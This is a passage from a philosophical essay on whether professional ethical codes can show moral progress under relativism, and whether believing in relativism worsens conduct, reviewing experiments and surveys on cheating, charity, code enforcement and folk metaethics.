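In 1948, the World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Geneva, a modern version of the Hippocratic Oath. Doctors who take it promise not to let race, religion, nationality, politics or social standing affect how they treat patients, and to put the health of the patient first. Czech and colleagues think we should read these provisions as an explicit rejection of Nazi medical ethics, although the declaration doesn't mention Nazi crimes. Almost everyone would call this change progress.

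A professional relativist can't easily call the change from Ramm's standard to that of 1948 progress. The change was an improvement by the 1948 standard but a decline by Ramm's, and professional relativism gives no other way to compare the two. A profession will nearly always think its present code better than the one it gave up. If Germany had won the war, its doctors would have celebrated the spread of Ramm's principles as progress too.

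An appraiser relativist can sincerely call the declaration progress by her own standard. Her judgment has content because her standard might condemn other changes that her profession is proud of. But she has to accept that Ramm's followers could use the word "progress" in the same way.

Sodoma (2019), in *Moral Relativism and the Possibility of Moral Progress*, argues that some relativists can do better. She builds on Velleman, whose theory makes reasons depend on people's need to understand one another. On such a theory, a community's way of life can improve by making its members more intelligible to themselves and each other. One of her main examples of progress is closing hermeneutical gaps, where people lack the concepts to make sense of an important part of their experience. Before anyone had the concept of sexual harassment, for example, the students of Lichtenberg's professor would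 have found it harder to explain, even to themselves, what was wrong with his passes at them.

Sodoma also criticises the assumption, often shared by relativists and their opponents, that each community is a harmonious whole with a single set of norms. German doctors were never like that. Even after the regime had expelled so many of them, some refused to carry out the sterilisation law. If a community always contains disagreement, its members can criticise and change its norms without appealing to an outside standard.

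This account explains how a profession can improve, but the Declaration of Geneva is a difficult example for it. Ramm's principles were not especially hard to understand, and most of the people they harmed knew what was being done to them. Wong's theory fits the case better. Ramm's ethics relied on falsehoods to justify the treatment of its victims, and the declaration doesn't, so doctors moved from an inadequate standard to an adequate one. A profession can make this kind of progress even if there is no single best code. By the same reasoning, not every revision is progress. Engineers may only have exchanged one adequate rule for another when they settled whether to accept payments from suppliers.

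A better code also doesn't guarantee better conduct. Germany already had strong guidance on the ethics of medical research before the Second World War, and doctors in asylums and concentration camps ignored it. In 1947 the Nuremberg judges set out principles for experiments on human beings, beginning with voluntary consent, but researchers in many countries went on experimenting on people who had not consented. In Tuskegee, Alabama, the United States Public Health Service continued until 1972 to study black men with syphilis without treating them.

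## Does belief in relativism weaken conduct under a code?

A critic may accept that relativism is coherent and that relativists can condemn the researchers who broke the Nuremberg principles, but still suspect that believing in relativism makes codes easier to ignore. Politicians make similar claims about whole societies. Scientific American's *Is Moral Relativism Really a Problem?* reports that in 2011 the American congressman Paul Ryan called moral relativism the biggest problem in America.

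The claim that belief in relativism weakens conduct is about cause and effect, so psychologists can test it. It is somewhat plausible at first, because an engineer who thinks signing off on work he hasn't seen is wrong only by some standards might feel that less is at stake when he is tempted by the fee. But Scientific American points out that relativists, like other people, have sympathy for others and want to stay out of prison and keep their friends. Those motives strongly deter murder but are weaker against a false inspection report, because the people it endangers are strangers who will probably never come to harm.

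### Cheating and giving after a prompt

Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak (2013) had some participants read a relativist argument for tolerating female genital mutilation, and others an absolutist argument against it. Those who read the relativist argument were more likely to cheat in a raffle with a real prize. In a second experiment, people who had read a relativist description of morality reported greater willingness to steal than people who had read an absolutist one.

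The two arguments in the first experiment differed in more than their metaethics. One group had just read that outsiders should tolerate a practice that injures girls, and the other had read that they should not. An appraiser relativist could also have argued against the practice, by her own standard. The plea for leniency, rather than the relativism, may therefore have led participants to cheat.

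Young and Durwin (2012), in *Moral realism as moral motivation*, tested generosity instead. Durwin collected money near subway stations in Boston for a charity that helps poor children, and 138 people stopped to talk to him. He asked some of them whether they agreed that some things are just morally right or wrong, wherever you are from. He asked others whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our values, so that no moral question has an absolute right answer. The rest heard only the usual appeal. In a second experiment, 191 people online answered a similar question, or one about the usefulness of online studies, and then said how much of $20 they would give to a charity of their choice. The numbers of street donors in the table are calculated from the published test statistics.

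| Opening question | Street donors | Average gift named online | Would give something online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some things are just right or wrong | 23 of 46 | $9.86 | 59 of 74 |
| Morality depends on culture and upbringing | 11 of 45 | $7.32 | 52 of 58 |
| No question about morality | 11 of 47 | $6.17 | 53 of 59 |

The realist question doubled the rate of giving on the street. Online, where the gifts were hypothetical, the gap between the realist and relativist groups was about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. The relativist group never gave less than the group that heard no moral question. So if the results are right, a reminder that morality is objective makes people more generous, but a relativist prompt doesn't make them less so. The relativist question may have had no effect because people already tend to be relativists about charity, but in that case the experiment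 can't show that relativism lowered anyone's generosity.

The street result is also fragile. If four of the 23 donors had kept their money, neither difference from the other two groups would have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Durwin made the appeals knowing what result he hoped for, although Young and Durwin report the same basic pattern among canvassers who didn't know. Only one of the people he questioned disagreed with the view he put to them, whichever it was. People who would agree with whichever view they hear probably don't hold a firm belief about the matter, and a professional who has been a relativist for years may behave differently. Young and Durwin expected the effect to disappear if people heard both views, as students in an ethics course usually do.

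Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of either paper, and similar findings have replicated poorly. Both pairs of researchers built on a 2008 experiment in which people who had just recalled the Ten Commandments cheated less on a set of puzzles. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior*, 19 laboratories with 4,674 participants could not reproduce it. Another team largely failed to reproduce an experiment, designed much like Rai and Holyoak's, in which people cheated more after reading an argument against free will. These failures don't show that the two relativism papers are wrong, but they are a good reason not to rely heavily on those papers.

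Some further evidence supports the critics. Maddux, Galinsky and colleagues (2017) report eight studies with more than 2,200 participants, in which people who had lived in or visited several foreign countries behaved less morally than others. They attribute the difference to relativism, since seeing many moral codes may lead people to think that morality is relative. The studies followed people over time and included experiments as well as surveys, so they are stronger evidence than a single correlation. But someone who has lived in several countries has usually also spent years away from people who know them, and that alone could make them behave worse.

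### What Forsyth's questionnaire measures

Most research on relativism and conduct at work uses a questionnaire that the psychologist Donelson Forsyth published in 1980. It scores each person separately on idealism, roughly concern about harming others, and relativism. The original version has ten statements for each, and people mark how far they agree with them. O’Boyle and Forsyth (2021), in *Individual differences in ethics positions*, shortened the questionnaire after testing it on more than 13,000 people.

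Forsyth describes people who score high on his relativism scale as believing that universal moral principles are of little value in making moral judgments. That belief is about how to decide what to do, whereas metaethical relativism is about what makes such decisions correct, and many of the statements on the scale are not about that.

| Statement on the relativism scale, in short | Could a moral realist agree? |
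|---|---|
| No ethical principle is so important that it belongs in any code | Yes, if she thinks all principles have exceptions |
| What is ethical varies with the situation and the society | Yes, if the same principle requires different acts in different circumstances |
| Dealings between people are so complex that each person should be free to form his or her own code | Yes, if she values freedom more than uniform rules |
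| Different moralities cannot be compared for rightness | No |

W. D. Ross, a realist, thought any duty could give way to a weightier one, so he might have scored fairly high. A group relativist who thinks her profession's rules bind her without exception might score low.

The first statement is a particular problem for anyone studying codes, because people who agree with it have already said that a code could do without any given principle. If they break codes more often than others, this shows that people who think little of moral rules tend to break them, but not whether believing that moral truth is relative has any effect.

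The best-known evidence is a meta-analysis published in 2010 by Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño, which combines the results of more than thirty years of research on unethical decisions at work. An earlier version, *The who, when, and where of unethical choices*, reports that people with a less relativistic moral philosophy were less likely to plan unethical choices and to carry them out. The same was true of people who were less manipulative, reasoned about morality in a more developed way, or liked their jobs better.

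These are correlations, and misconduct could be influencing belief rather than the reverse. Someone who has padded his expenses for years has a motive to believe that no rule is absolute, much as the participants who ignored their own coin toss had a motive to think they had been fair. Manipulativeness might also lead a person both to cheat and to agree with statements that excuse cheating. The link is still useful to a professional body because it suggests that members who regard rules as negotiable are a risk, whatever their metaethics.

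### What codes achieve

Belief in relativism can weaken a code's effect on conduct only if the code has one. Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño pooled earlier studies and found that having a code made no detectable difference to unethical choices, while enforcing one did. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, a University of Maryland dissertation that also pools earlier studies, finds that codes themselves improve decisions and conduct, as do enforcement and support from top management.

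The two results conflict less than they seem to, because organisations differ in what they do after writing a code. Muel Kaptein's *Toward Effective Codes* (2011) examines a code's content, how often and how well an organisation communicates it, and whether senior and local managers act on it. Together with the existence of a code, these factors explain 32 per cent of the unethical behaviour observed in the workplace. Global Integrity, which monitors corruption, similarly reports that breaches of the codes many governments have adopted since the 1990s too often go unpunished. Stuart Gilman, who studied public-service codes around the world for the World Bank in 2005, found that violations multiply when staff regularly see their seniors break a code. Davis's theory predicts this, because he argues that each member's reason to comply depends on the others complying.

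Most of this research concerns companies and governments, which can dismiss people who break their codes. An engineering society that hardly ever disciplines anyone is closer to the organisations that have a code but don't enforce it. Where members comply because a code is enforced, their metaethical views should matter little, since Paul loses as much from a penalty whether he is a relativist or a realist. Relativism could affect only the part of a code that depends on conscience.

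Two studies tested whether moral appeals or oaths make people more honest. Gerald Pruckner and Rupert Sausgruber (2013) studied newspaper stands where buyers were trusted to pay into a locked box. A notice that stealing a paper was illegal had little effect. A notice appealing to honesty raised the average payment, although only to about a quarter of the price. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 British and American participants in a game where they could earn more by evading a tax. Ten of the oaths raised compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the others had no reliable effect. The wording evidently matters, which supports Lichtenberg's view that a code has to be specific.

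Signing a statement before a game is arguably only a promise, whereas a doctor's oath is public and meant to last for life, and breaking it puts her whole moral standing in question. An experiment can't reproduce that, and comparing doctors who swear an oath with doctors who don't is difficult because the law also punishes much of what the oath forbids. The laboratory studies show that asking people to commit to honesty can have a small immediate effect, even though nobody first asked them whether honesty was objectively good. How long such an effect lasts in a working life is unknown.

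### Relativists about some things

The worry about relativism assumes that many people are relativists, but survey results on this conflict. The psychologist Jennifer Wright and a co-researcher, who described their study in *Scientific American*, asked more than 100 American students and online workers whether one person, both or neither was right in various moral disagreements. About 64 per cent of all responses were relativist. When two people disagreed about abortion, around half the participants said both were right, and more than two thirds did when the two came from different cultures.

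*Moral progress, knowledge and error* (2022) reports a similar result for ordinary people and for philosophers and philosophy students. Most people in both groups did not believe in objective moral progress, knowledge or error, and they regarded these as little or no more objective than progress, knowledge and error about social conventions or personal preferences. But *Are People Implicitly Moral Objectivists?* (2021) turns three of Enoch's thought experiments into survey questions and finds that people are objectivists, even if they might deny it when asked directly. Some of the conflict probably comes from the questions, since a person who says that both sides are "right" about abortion may mean only that both are entitled to their opinion.

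The answers also vary with the subject, as they did in the survey about abortion and bank robbery. *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others*, by Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley (2012), finds that people regard the wrongness of bad acts as more objective than the goodness of good ones, and a moral belief as more objective when they think most others share it. A rule against false inspection reports condemns a bad act, and nearly everybody agrees with it, so even people who call themselves relativists are likely to regard false reports as objectively wrong. Relativist attitudes should be most common about clauses that already divide members, such as the ban on assisted dying.

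Relativism also has effects that a profession might welcome. In an earlier study by Wright and colleagues, participants learnt that another person rejected one of their moral judgments. Those who leaned towards relativism were more willing to deal with that person and help them. Goodwin and Darley found that people who took a moral belief to be objective were more closed to disagreement and thought worse of those who disagreed. This tolerance is useful to a nurse, who has to care for patients whose way of life she dislikes. It could be harmful among colleagues. The engineers' code requires members to report violations they know about, and an engineer who tolerates other people's standards may let a false report pass. None of these studies measured whether this happens.

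People also know what impression relativism gives. In *Signaling (in)tolerance* (2024), David Moss and colleagues found that people regard relativists as more tolerant and empathetic, and objectivists as more serious about morality. Participants asked to please someone who agreed or disagreed with them changed their stated views on metaethics accordingly. Those told only that such a person would evaluate them did not, so it is unclear how often people adjust their answers in ordinary life. But a nursing student who calls ethics relative could be showing that she will not look down on her patients, and an instructor may be wrong to think she is rejecting the code.

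Even firm evidence that belief in relativism worsens conduct would not show that relativism is false. A patient who overestimates his chances may face an operation more calmly than one who knows the true odds, but his estimate is still wrong. If belief in relativism did make engineers careless, engineering schools would have a reason not to encourage it, whether or not the theory was true.

Surveys of ordinary people bear more directly on claims about what moral words mean. They would support contextualism, for example, if speakers routinely accepted that two people who disagree can both be right. Speakers accept this about abortion far more readily than about robbery, so the surveys don't clearly support any one account of "wrong". People can also misdescribe their own language. Most English speakers use "the" correctly but would explain it poorly, and they may be no better at explaining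 "wrong".
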